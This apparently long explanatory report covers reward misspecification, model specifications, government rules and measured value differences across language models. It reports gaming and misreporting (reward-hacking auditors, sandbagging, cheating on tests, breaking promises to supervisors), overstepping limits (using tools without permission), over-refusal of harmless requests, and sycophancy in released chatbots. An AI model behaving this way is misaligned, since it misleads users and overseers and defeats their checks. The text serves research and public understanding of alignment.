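It's less clear how much of this carries over to a finished assistant. Christian and colleagues infer the effect on assistants from the words that reward models score highest, and a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" in one-word answers may not predict much about restaurant advice. The reward models they trained themselves were also small, with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

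### Why whatever the reward omits gets worse

A reward model could predict people's choices perfectly and still leave out something the developer wants. Researchers use the term "objective misspecification" for a gap between what developers reward and what they want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves conditions under which such a gap does serious harm.

In this model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each. A machine acts for this person, but its reward depends on only some of the attributes. Every attribute uses limited resources, so the machine can't increase them all forever. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The machine keeps changing the world to increase its reward.

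The paper's first theorem is that if the machine's changes settle into a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward ends up at its minimum. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum in that state. The machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward includes. This would increase the reward, so the state could not be final. The reward doesn't have to penalise the omitted attribute for this to happen, because resources used on that attribute could increase the reward if used elsewhere.

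An attribute at its floor might still be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the final result is as bad as you like. Pick any level of well-being for the person, however low. The person is certain to end up below it if two conditions hold:

- The set of states that are both achievable and at least that good is compact, which means closed and bounded. Roughly, if you change the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable.
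- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

The first condition has to hold for every level of well-being. When it does, the loss is guaranteed whichever attributes the developer includes, as long as at least one is missing, and however the machine increases its reward. When it doesn't, a machine can maximise at least one incomplete reward without this loss being guaranteed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, given some technical assumptions, diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the condition. As each attribute grows, further resources put into it must bring less and less benefit, shrinking towards zero. Moving resources to the rewarded attributes may help at first, but eventually each further gain is worth less than what is lost from the other attributes.

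If two developers leave different things out of their rewards, their systems will fail in different ways. Suppose an answer about the restaurant has room for 90 words, which the assistant divides between practical advice, warnings and reassurance. The value of each part to the reader is the square root of its word count, so the first few words of each matter most. Both developers reward practical advice, but developer A forgets to reward reassurance and developer B forgets to reward warnings.

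| | Advice | Warnings | Reassurance | Total value to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, evenly split | 30 words | 30 words | 30 words | 16.4 |
| Trained on A's reward | 45 words | 45 words | 0 words | 13.4 |
| Trained on B's reward | 45 words | 0 words | 45 words | 13.4 |

Each developer's own measure would rise by 22%, from 11.0 to 13.4, while the reader's total would fall by 18%. A benchmark that measured only the total would rate the two assistants as equally good, even though A's would scare people out of reasonable plans and B's would let them go ahead with bad ones.

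The loss is limited here because the number of words of warning in an answer can't fall below zero. The second theorem covers cases where the worst possible outcome is much worse. B's assistant could do worse than omit the warning, for example by telling the reader that restaurants are a safe investment.

The theorem is about a machine that goes on increasing its reward indefinitely, and developers don't train real assistants that way. The penalty for leaving the reference model is there partly to stop training before it reaches an extreme. With a high enough β, the warnings would get shorter without disappearing. The theorem is best read as describing the direction of change as optimisation gets stronger, not as a forecast for any particular product.

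One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study is for the machine to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any increase in a well-chosen reward would be a real gain. But developers would have to protect things they hadn't thought of. The β penalty is a crude version of this remedy, since it discourages every change to the model's answers, including the ones the developer wants.

Another remedy is to keep updating the reward. This can provably make the person steadily better off if the machine doesn't waste resources, it changes the world slowly compared with how fast people can respond, and each new reward covers the attributes that currently matter most. If the machine might be wasteful, the best guarantee available comes from switching it off immediately, which gains nothing.

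### A flawed reward in a released product

OpenAI had to make a correction of this sort in April 2025, after it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

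According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI noted that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also seemed to worsen the problem in some cases.

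The formula shows how an extra signal could have such a large effect. OpenAI did not publish the real weights, and the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the main reward scores the blunt answer about the restaurant 1 point higher than the soothing one. At β = 0.25, the model gives the soothing answer only 2% of the time. If a signal from user ratings then adds 1.5 points to the soothing answer, that answer leads by half a point and the model gives it 88% of the time. In this kind of training, a modest change in the balance of rewards can reverse a model's usual answer.

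OpenAI's checks didn't stop the release. The standard tests looked good, and in small trials people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. The user trials were probably never going to reveal the problem, because they measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, which was whether people liked the answers.

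The release finished on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The explanation of what went wrong is OpenAI's own, and outsiders can't check which signal caused most of the harm. The rollback does show that the update caused the problem, since the same product behaved this way less with the earlier model.

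### Whether flawed rewards make models differ

The example of the two developers suggests that flawed rewards drive models apart, and something similar has happened in a real training project. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as an auditor to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first tried one reward that scored how concerning the auditor's findings were and another that scored whether it had identified a behaviour the researchers had planted.

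Both led to reward hacking, in which the model scored well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established. Neither kind of auditor is useful, but the two would mislead the people relying on them in different ways.

The small auditor did better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model instead of scoring each separately. It also had to investigate some models with nothing to hide, or it would accuse too many of them. With both changes, it scored 72.7 on audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6.

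A reward can also be so vague that what a model learns depends on chance. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small Qwen model choose its own reward, from 0 to 9, after each answer. Most of the questions were about the model itself. Zhong ran this 60 times from the same starting model, with the same questions in the same order, and got a different character nearly every time. Some versions claimed to have human-like feelings, one became a loyal follower of the Party, and another produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. One learned to declare that its answer deserved full marks. Zhong calls it a toy project, and no company would train a product this way. Still, it shows that when a reward hardly constrains what models do, they can turn out very different even if their developers make identical choices.

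But some flaws are likely to be common to many companies. People in general may rate agreeable answers a little too highly, and any company with a popular chatbot can collect thumbs-up ratings. If several companies train on these ratings, their models could all become more sycophantic, and so more alike. Misspecification therefore seems to tend to separate a company's models from the rest when the error comes from that company's choice of reward rather than from human judgement.

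### Models that learn to please the grader

Different rewards can also produce similar models in another way. In the examples so far, each model learned a habit that its reward happened to favour, such as giving blunt answers. A capable model might instead learn to work out what its grader (whatever process scores its answers) will score highly, and then do that.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the right thing, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend.

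The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They took two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python), while users preferred ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers measured

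grader gap = share of comprehensions in the first copy − share of comprehensions in the second

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader's preferences over users'. The documents had to describe a disagreement between the grader and users because otherwise a model might assume that users wanted whatever the grader rewarded. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt instead would not have worked well. When the researchers tried a similar test on GPT-5.5, the model identified the contrast between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that users would prefer.

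To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the measurement identified the right target for each version. The gap also rose from 33 to 86 percentage points with a version of the same model that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack.

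The main experiment used checkpoints from one of OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs for its o3 model. This run was meant to improve o3's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints generally sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, the gap changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

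The team then tried something with higher stakes than coding style. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. This is how often the two checkpoints broke the promise:

| | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
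| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not cause its dishonesty. They could, however, make it honest by changing what it believed about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account of this work, reports the same pattern in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

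Højmark and colleagues also collect signs of similar behaviour in other models. Early in training, versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and adjusted their output to match. A Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. Models from rival companies thus show some of the same tendencies, but these examples don't measure reward-seeking in the strict sense, because a model can cheat out of habit without any idea of what its grader rewards.

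The measurements come mostly from coding tasks and from unreleased checkpoints of a model that is now old, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, which has public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the trend. This may be because o3 went through much more reinforcement learning than Olmo did, but the two models differ in many other ways.

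### Why varied training may favour pleasing the grader

The variety of training tasks might also explain why some models become reward-seeking and others don't. *Physics of RL*, which uses a toy mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test hypotheses like this one.

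Suppose a training run has 10,000 steps, split evenly across 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can help in about 1,000 steps. With 1,000 kinds of task, the same trick can help in only about 10. Working out what the grader rewards can help in all 10,000 steps either way, so training has far more opportunities to strengthen it than to strengthen any single trick.

In the toy model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end, even if it is very rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in how common reward-seeking is at the start multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor (a rough power law). Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which reinforcement learning amplifies whatever a model already tends to do. Companies that give their models different tendencies before reinforcement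 learning might therefore get different results from equally varied tasks.

If the hypothesis is right, developers are in an awkward position, because varied training is also the obvious cure for narrow bad habits. If a model gives soothing answers only because they scored well in training, developers can add tasks where such answers score badly. But a reward-seeking model would learn what the grader rewards in those tasks too. It would keep getting high scores, so training would not correct its reward-seeking.

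If this does happen widely, the two models in the restaurant example may have learned the same thing. Developer A rewards the blunt answer and developer B the soothing one, and their models behave differently. But if both are reward-seeking, both have learned to give whatever answer they think will score well. In what looks like a test of honesty, both may give the blunt answer. After release, where it is less obvious who is grading or whether anyone is, their answers could diverge again. Tests would then make the two models look more alike than they are in use.

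Similar models may also conflict. If two agents are negotiating against each other and each believes that its grader rewards winning, their shared disposition gives them a reason to clash.

Such models may also differ in disposition. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a model could have any of several motivations close to reward-seeking, and that some are at least as plausible as wanting a high reward on the current task. These motivations carry different risks. Two models could score equally well with their graders and still behave differently once that was no longer possible.

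## Written rules for models: where they differ and what they leave open

Developers can also base a reward on a written document that describes how the model should behave. Another model grades answers by how well they fit the description. Companies with different documents then reward different behaviour on purpose, whereas many of the differences from training data are accidental.

Several of these documents are public, unlike most companies' training data. But no document settles every case, and models trained on the same one often make different choices where it is unclear.

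### How a document becomes a training signal

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, describe three methods that developers have used:

- **Constitutional AI**, which Anthropic introduced, uses the document at two stages. First, the model criticises its own answers against a written principle and rewrites them, and developers fine-tune it on the new versions. Later, a model judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and its choices replace human ones in reinforcement learning.
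- **Rule-based rewards**, from OpenAI, break the document into yes-or-no statements such as "contains profanity". A grading model decides which of them are true of an answer, and its verdicts become part of the reward.
- **Deliberative alignment**, also from OpenAI, teaches a model to reason through the relevant rules before it answers.

Suppose a company tells its model to warn people about serious financial risks and also to respect their decisions. Someone asks about putting all their savings into a friend's restaurant. If the grader gives the first rule more weight here, it scores the blunt answer above the soothing one, and training makes the blunt answer relatively more likely. If the grader finds no reason in the rules to prefer either answer, it gives both the same score. Under the exponential formula for reward training, answers with equal scores keep the relative probabilities they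 had in the reference model. A model therefore tends to keep its earlier behaviour where a document gives no guidance or conflicting guidance.

Training can also lag behind the written rules. When OpenAI published its latest Model Spec, its current models did not yet fully reflect it and the company was exploring new training methods, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). A difference between two companies' documents is therefore only weak evidence that their models differ.

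### Three developers' rules compared

OpenAI published its current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values because instructions don't cover every situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values that now organise the document: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

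Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. It contains a short list of absolute prohibitions, which Anthropic calls hard constraints, and otherwise relies mostly on Claude's judgement. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes OpenAI's values as rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. He thinks the October revision of the Model Spec may have widened the contrast, partly because OpenAI removed or played down instructions to love humanity and be curious.

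Microsoft's Humanist AI Code of Conduct is still a draft. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), Microsoft had not yet used it in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. The draft therefore can't explain how Microsoft's existing models behave.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the five levels the company uses to rank conflicting instructions: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root-level rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation. "Developer" here means what Anthropic calls an operator, such as the kitchenware shop with the kettle assistant. Guidelines are weak defaults that a user can override without mentioning them.

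Anthropic also has Claude trust Anthropic most, then operators, then users, but this is not a strict ranking. Users have some protections that operators can't remove. For example, the shop could stop Claude from discussing anything except kitchenware, but Claude should still tell the customer what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere. Claude may also refuse a request from Anthropic that it considers clearly unethical. Microsoft's draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, but it doesn't set out whose instructions a model should follow when people disagree.

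The companies differ more on when a model may refuse. OpenAI has a set of red lines, which the October revision left unchanged, and it discourages the model from adding aims of its own. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. If a user's plan seems unwise, the model should raise its concerns and then leave the decision to the user. For example, it might point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat that prediction as the user's decision.

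Anthropic lets Claude weigh a request's harms against its benefits, even when no hard constraint applies. Claude may decline as a "conscientious objector", meaning it refuses openly rather than sabotaging the work. Anthropic also warns that refusing has downsides, so it doesn't present refusal as the safe choice whenever Claude is in doubt.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules differ on helping legal but harmful businesses. Zhang and colleagues note that the April 2025 Model Spec included an example in which OpenAI wanted the model to write a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns. Anthropic's approach leaves Claude more room to object or decline, though Claude might reasonably decide to help because a legal company can easily get such a plan elsewhere.

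The three documents largely agree that an agent should not break a rule to finish a task. Suppose an agent has to publish a sales report by five o'clock, but the publishing tool requires approval from a manager who has gone home. The agent has found a colleague's password that would bypass the check. Microsoft wants the model to fail the task rather than work around the rule. Anthropic wants Claude to report that it can't see a way to do the task as specified rather than get around a safeguard. OpenAI's new text also rules out indirect routes, so the agent could not ask a second agent to use the password.

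OpenAI and Anthropic also both warn against the common excuse that a model is only in a test, so its actions have no consequences. OpenAI now tells its models to treat side effects as real, even in what looks like a simulation, unless someone with the authority tells them otherwise. Anthropic wants Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal.

Even so, some of OpenAI's protections depend on what the user wants. The October revision moved the rule on controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly waive it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he reports a view that it makes little practical difference because users could already authorise side effects.

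All three companies want models to accept shutdown. OpenAI, in its new section on oversight, asks the model to support correction and flag disagreements. Anthropic lets Claude object but not use illegitimate means, such as deception, to resist. Two agents built to follow these rules could disagree about whether to begin a task, but neither should resist a person who tries to stop it.

### A search for cases that the rules don't settle

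To find such cases, Zhang and colleagues generated requests that set one reasonable value against another. They began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty", and drew 150,000 random pairs. Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 each wrote about a third of the requests. For each pair, a model wrote one fairly neutral request and two in which the user already favoured one of the values.

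After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, the team had more than 410,000 requests. Of these, it identified about 300,000 that differed enough to draw different behaviour from models. In one request, an internet company serves both wealthy cities and poor rural areas, and the user asks whether it should charge poorer communities less. Claude Opus 4 strongly supported lower prices for them, while GPT-4.1 emphasised profitability.

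Twelve models answered the requests: five Claude models, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. The researchers then measured how far apart the answers were. Models give unreliable numbers when asked for a score directly, so Claude 4 Opus first described a range of possible answers to each request, from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it). A model then matched each real answer to the closest description.

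Each request involves two values, so each answer gets two scores. The disagreement on a request is

*D* = the larger of SD(scores on value 1) and SD(scores on value 2)

where SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average. Suppose six models score 6 on social equity and the other six score 3. The average is 4.5, every score is 1.5 away from it, and so the standard deviation is 1.5. Zhang and colleagues used 1.5 as their threshold for high disagreement. A standard deviation can't be more than half the distance between the highest and lowest scores, so at this threshold at least two models must be 3 points apart. That is the distance between strongly favouring a value and being neutral about it.

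At least one pair of models differed significantly on more than 220,000 of the requests. The models diverged substantially as a group on more than 70,000, nearly a quarter of the total.

Some of the differences were between companies. On requests where the models disagreed strongly, responses from Claude models tended to express ethical responsibility more often than the others, those from OpenAI's models favoured efficiency, and those from Gemini and Grok showed more emotional depth. On other values, such as business effectiveness, models from the same company often differed widely.

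The team also looked for outliers, answers at least 4 points away from those of nine or more of the other eleven models. Grok 4 produced the most, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Grok 4 tended to answer requests that other models considered harmful, such as one for a shocking comedy routine about suicide, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes refused fairly harmless ones. When a student asked for code to sort a list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other Claude models offered to teach the student instead, because the code was for an assignment.

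### Whether disagreement reveals faults in the rules

Zhang and colleagues also checked five OpenAI models against the April 2025 Model Spec, which they describe as the only detailed public specification at the time. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each read the whole document and judged whether an answer was compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. An answer failed if at least two of the three judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous. These are the results for three samples of 1,000 requests:

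| Requests in the sample | At least one model fails | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The pattern was stronger when the researchers divided requests by how much OpenAI's models disagreed. All five models failed on 9.7% of the requests with the most disagreement, compared with 0.7% of those with the least. When one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer, the rate for the requests with the most disagreement rose to 49.4%.

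The researchers argue that when models disagree and all their answers fail under the rules, this points to faults in the document. Models that disagree give a wide range of answers, so at least one should be acceptable if the rules are clear. If none is, perhaps no answer could satisfy all the rules.

Chance is unlikely to explain why all five models sometimes fail together, even if these requests are harder and each model fails on them more often. If each model in the table's last sample failed independently at the same rate, that rate would have to be about 29% for at least one to fail on 82.1% of requests. All five would then fail on only about 0.2% of requests, not 5.1%. The failures are therefore connected, but not necessarily by a contradiction in the rules. The five models share a developer and may share flaws in training, and the judges may share a mistaken reading.

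The individual cases support the researchers' explanation better than the percentages do. Models were supposed to assume that users have good intentions, but other rules restricted dangerous information. When someone asked for risky information that might serve legitimate research, a helpful answer could break those restrictions, while a refusal could break the rule about good intentions. In another case, all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. They failed despite agreeing, because the Spec called for presenting views from across a range of opinion. But it also called for accuracy, and it's not obvious that refusing was a mistake.

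The judges often disagreed about what the rules required. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of 5,000 answers, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini. On average, two judges agreed about 72% of the time, but judges who flagged answers at random at these rates would have agreed about 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42

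A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so 0.42 is moderate. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. The judge o3 approved because the course contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate, and either reading is defensible.

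### Why models under one specification disagree

Models from the same company often disagreed, even though they had the same written rules. After removing similar requests, the team still had 26,295 with high disagreement among OpenAI's models and 20,790 among Claude models.

Unclear rules are probably one reason. If a grader interprets a rule differently from one answer to the next, the training signal is inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues think models then resolve the conflict in different ways. They may fall back on the behavior of their reference models, which may differ between a company's large and small models.

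Some differences had causes other than how the models interpreted the rules. Anthropic had added a separate filter to Claude 4 Opus, but not Claude 4 Sonnet, to block dangerous biological information, and it stopped Opus from giving a user a study plan for synthetic biology. Several larger models refused to write code using the word "unsafe" in the programming language Rust, where it names an ordinary feature, while smaller models answered correctly. A clearer specification might not have prevented either mistake.

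More detail could help with real ambiguity, but only if it covers the difficult cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's October 2026 Spec have answers that several considerations already support. Such examples don't teach a model what to do when the considerations conflict.

The study is good evidence that models disagree, but its percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. Models wrote the requests to be difficult, and random pairs of values may not resemble the conflicts people bring to a chatbot. The values came from conversations with Claude, and Claude models did most of the scoring, so the measurements may be most sensitive to differences that Claude can detect. The judge o3 was also one of the models tested. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and suggest adding human judgements. They also accept that gaps in a specification aren't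 the only cause of the differences they found. All twelve models date from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI has since revised the Spec several times.

### Rules that governments add

Regulation limits companies' choices about what their documents require. In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued interim measures for generative AI, which took effect that August. The measures require services offered to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or undermine national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

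Chinese regulators have turned these broad duties into tests. In a February 2024 technical document, they told developers to prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid politics altogether. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. China also added AI provisions to its Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026 (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026, *Who Governs the Machine?*).

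The United States took a different approach with a July 2025 executive order on "woke AI", which covers language models that federal agencies buy. Its two principles are that models should be truthful and accurate, including about history, and that they should be ideologically neutral. Developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the ideology it opposes, so critics can fairly question how neutral this standard is.

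In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to put the principles into contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Companies can show compliance partly by disclosing documents such as a model's instructions or specification, so written rules now also serve as evidence that a government buyer can check.

The Chinese and American rules could require opposite answers to the same question. If a user asks about the killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989, a full and accurate answer would fit the American principle of truthfulness but could break Chinese content rules. A company that wanted to sell in both countries would probably need two versions of its product, or at least different filters.

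The scope of each country's rules limits this conflict. The American order doesn't cover what companies sell to private customers, and the Chinese measures don't cover services that are unavailable to the public in mainland China. But companies often train one model for many markets, so one government's rules may affect users elsewhere. Such rules might contribute to the national leanings that researchers have measured in models, but those studies can't separate the effects of law from those of training data or a developer's own choices.

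### How added instructions changed Grok overnight

A developer can also change a model's behaviour without new training. In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI apologised a few days later and published its own account of the cause.

xAI blamed an update to the software around the bot, not the underlying language model. The update, which went live late on 7 July, added old instructions that xAI had meant to stop using. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply engagingly, like a human. When users wrote extremist posts, Grok matched their tone instead of refusing. The instructions were active for about 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot's replies the next afternoon.

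xAI found the responsible lines by running experiments in which it removed or changed parts of the instructions. This is the same kind of test as deleting the retailer's instruction in the kettle example. Outsiders can't repeat xAI's experiments on the system as it was that week, and the company had an interest in describing the problem as one that was easy to fix. Still, the bot's behaviour changed far faster than retraining would normally allow.

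Training probably mattered too. The instructions didn't mention Hitler, and a model more inclined to refuse might have matched a rude tone without repeating extremist views. Giving the same instructions to other companies' models would test this.

A second problem appeared that month in the newly released Grok 4. When users asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, the model sometimes searched for what Elon Musk, xAI's founder, had written on the subject. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, but identified xAI as its maker and looked for the company's view. xAI responded by changing the model's instructions again.

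## How different deployed models are, and how alike

Grok's focus on Elon Musk also appears in tests of whom models admire. In an interactive demonstration of AI models' opinions built by the organisation CivAI, nearly all the models chose Gandhi as their favourite person, but two Grok models always chose Musk, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Grok's answers make it seem that each company's models have their own values, but the other models answered so similarly that rival companies' products seem hard to tell apart. How different models appear also depends a good deal on how researchers ask.

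### How forced choice produces a ranking

A chatbot may decline to name a favourite politician. Forced choice avoids this by giving the model two options and requiring it to pick one. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* uses this method to rank prominent people, companies and countries. The questions include which of two people the model trusts more to do the right thing and which of two countries it would rather see gain influence.

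Like Bladon and Bent, the researchers ask about every pair in both orders. A list of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs, so it would need 9,900 questions for each wording. The model gives a brief reason and then picks A or B. The researchers leave out refusals.

They then fit the Bradley-Terry formula, as developers do when they train a reward model. Here the choices come from the model, and the scores belong to the people or countries it compared. The researchers convert each score *s* to an Elo rating, the kind that chess players use:

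Elo = 1500 + 400 × *s* / ln(10)

The scale is set so that a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1. A 191-point gap means odds of 3 to 1, so the model would pick the higher-rated person three times out of four.

The formula gives scores even when the choices don't form a ranking. Suppose a model picks Ann over Ben, Ben over Cal and Cal over Ann, regardless of which name is listed first. If these are the only comparisons, all three get the same score, just as they would if the model had no preference. Refusals can also distort the result, because the ranking then rests only on the comparisons the model answered.

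Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026) found clear differences between AI models in whom they favour, whom they trust and whose success they prefer. Their dashboard compares Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. All four answered under the same one-line instruction to be a helpful assistant, with extended reasoning switched off. These shared conditions make the comparison fair, but the results don't show whether the differences would persist under other conditions.

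### Whether values converge as models improve

The dashboard's method comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025). According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), Mazeika's team had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of about 500. The outcomes included saving lives, receiving money and giving an AI system more computing power.

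Mazeika and colleagues fitted a relative of the Bradley-Terry formula that the psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced. Each outcome has an average utility μ, a number for how strongly the model favours it, and a noise level σ for how much that utility varies from one choice to the next:

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Φ converts a distance on a bell curve into a probability. If two outcomes differ by 1 in utility and each has a noise level of 1, the model picks the higher-utility one 76% of the time. If each has a noise level of 0.5, that rises to 92%.

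A model's preferences are coherent if one set of utilities predicts most of its choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence improved as models got larger and that the utilities of different model families converged. The Center for AI Safety reports in its *AI Safety Newsletter #48* that preferences also became more structured as models scored better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It argues that models develop their own value systems, which are more than reflections of biases in the training data.

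If this convergence continues, the best models from rival companies should differ less in their values than weaker models do. But much of the agreement may be about easy choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that models agreed on a broad order in which saving a life beats receiving money, which beats owing it. Two models could agree on this order and still disagree about which lives to save first. Some models valued lives in certain countries more than lives in others, which the same newsletter lists as a problem.

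### The same choice inside a different task

Mazeika and colleagues checked that their results held under rewording and translation into seven languages. Trhlik and colleagues thought this check was too narrow, because people rarely ask a deployed model a question on its own. They had five models make the same kinds of choice while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or vlog script, and compared the results with a neutral version that had no writing task.

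In one experiment, models compared 15 countries on six traits, including which has "better vibes" and which is more democratic. Each model compared all 105 pairs of countries in both orders, on every trait and in five contexts, with 20 repeats, for a total of 126,000 questions. For each trait, the researchers tested whether a model's choices differed between each pair of contexts, and found a difference in 37% of the tests.

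The team also tested two smaller changes on one of the models, Llama-3.3-70B. Rewording the question produced a significant difference in 10% of tests, and changing the temperature, which controls how random the output is, did so in 5%. The threshold for significance was also 5%, so the temperature result is about what chance alone would produce. Changing the task had a much larger effect for this model too, with a significant difference in 37% of tests.

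More capable models did not choose more consistently across tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices changed most, with significant differences in 33 of 60 tests, and the small Llama-3.1-8B's changed least, with 15. This seems to conflict with the idea that larger models have more settled values, although five models are too few to establish a trend.

A second experiment repeated the utility method with 50 outcomes. The overall rankings were very similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. But about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the least stable categories were human life, animal welfare and the model's own preservation. The correlation is high largely because extreme outcomes, such as nuclear war, keep their rank whatever the task.

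The fitted utilities also imply exchange rates, such as how much money a model treats as worth one life. For the typical comparison of a life with a large sum, the highest rate across the five contexts was nearly twice the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for no region in the neutral version.

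A model writing a Reddit post may be imitating Reddit users while its own values stay the same. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its estimate of what the user expects. The distinction may not matter much to someone who relies on the post, but it matters for predicting what the same model would do as an agent.

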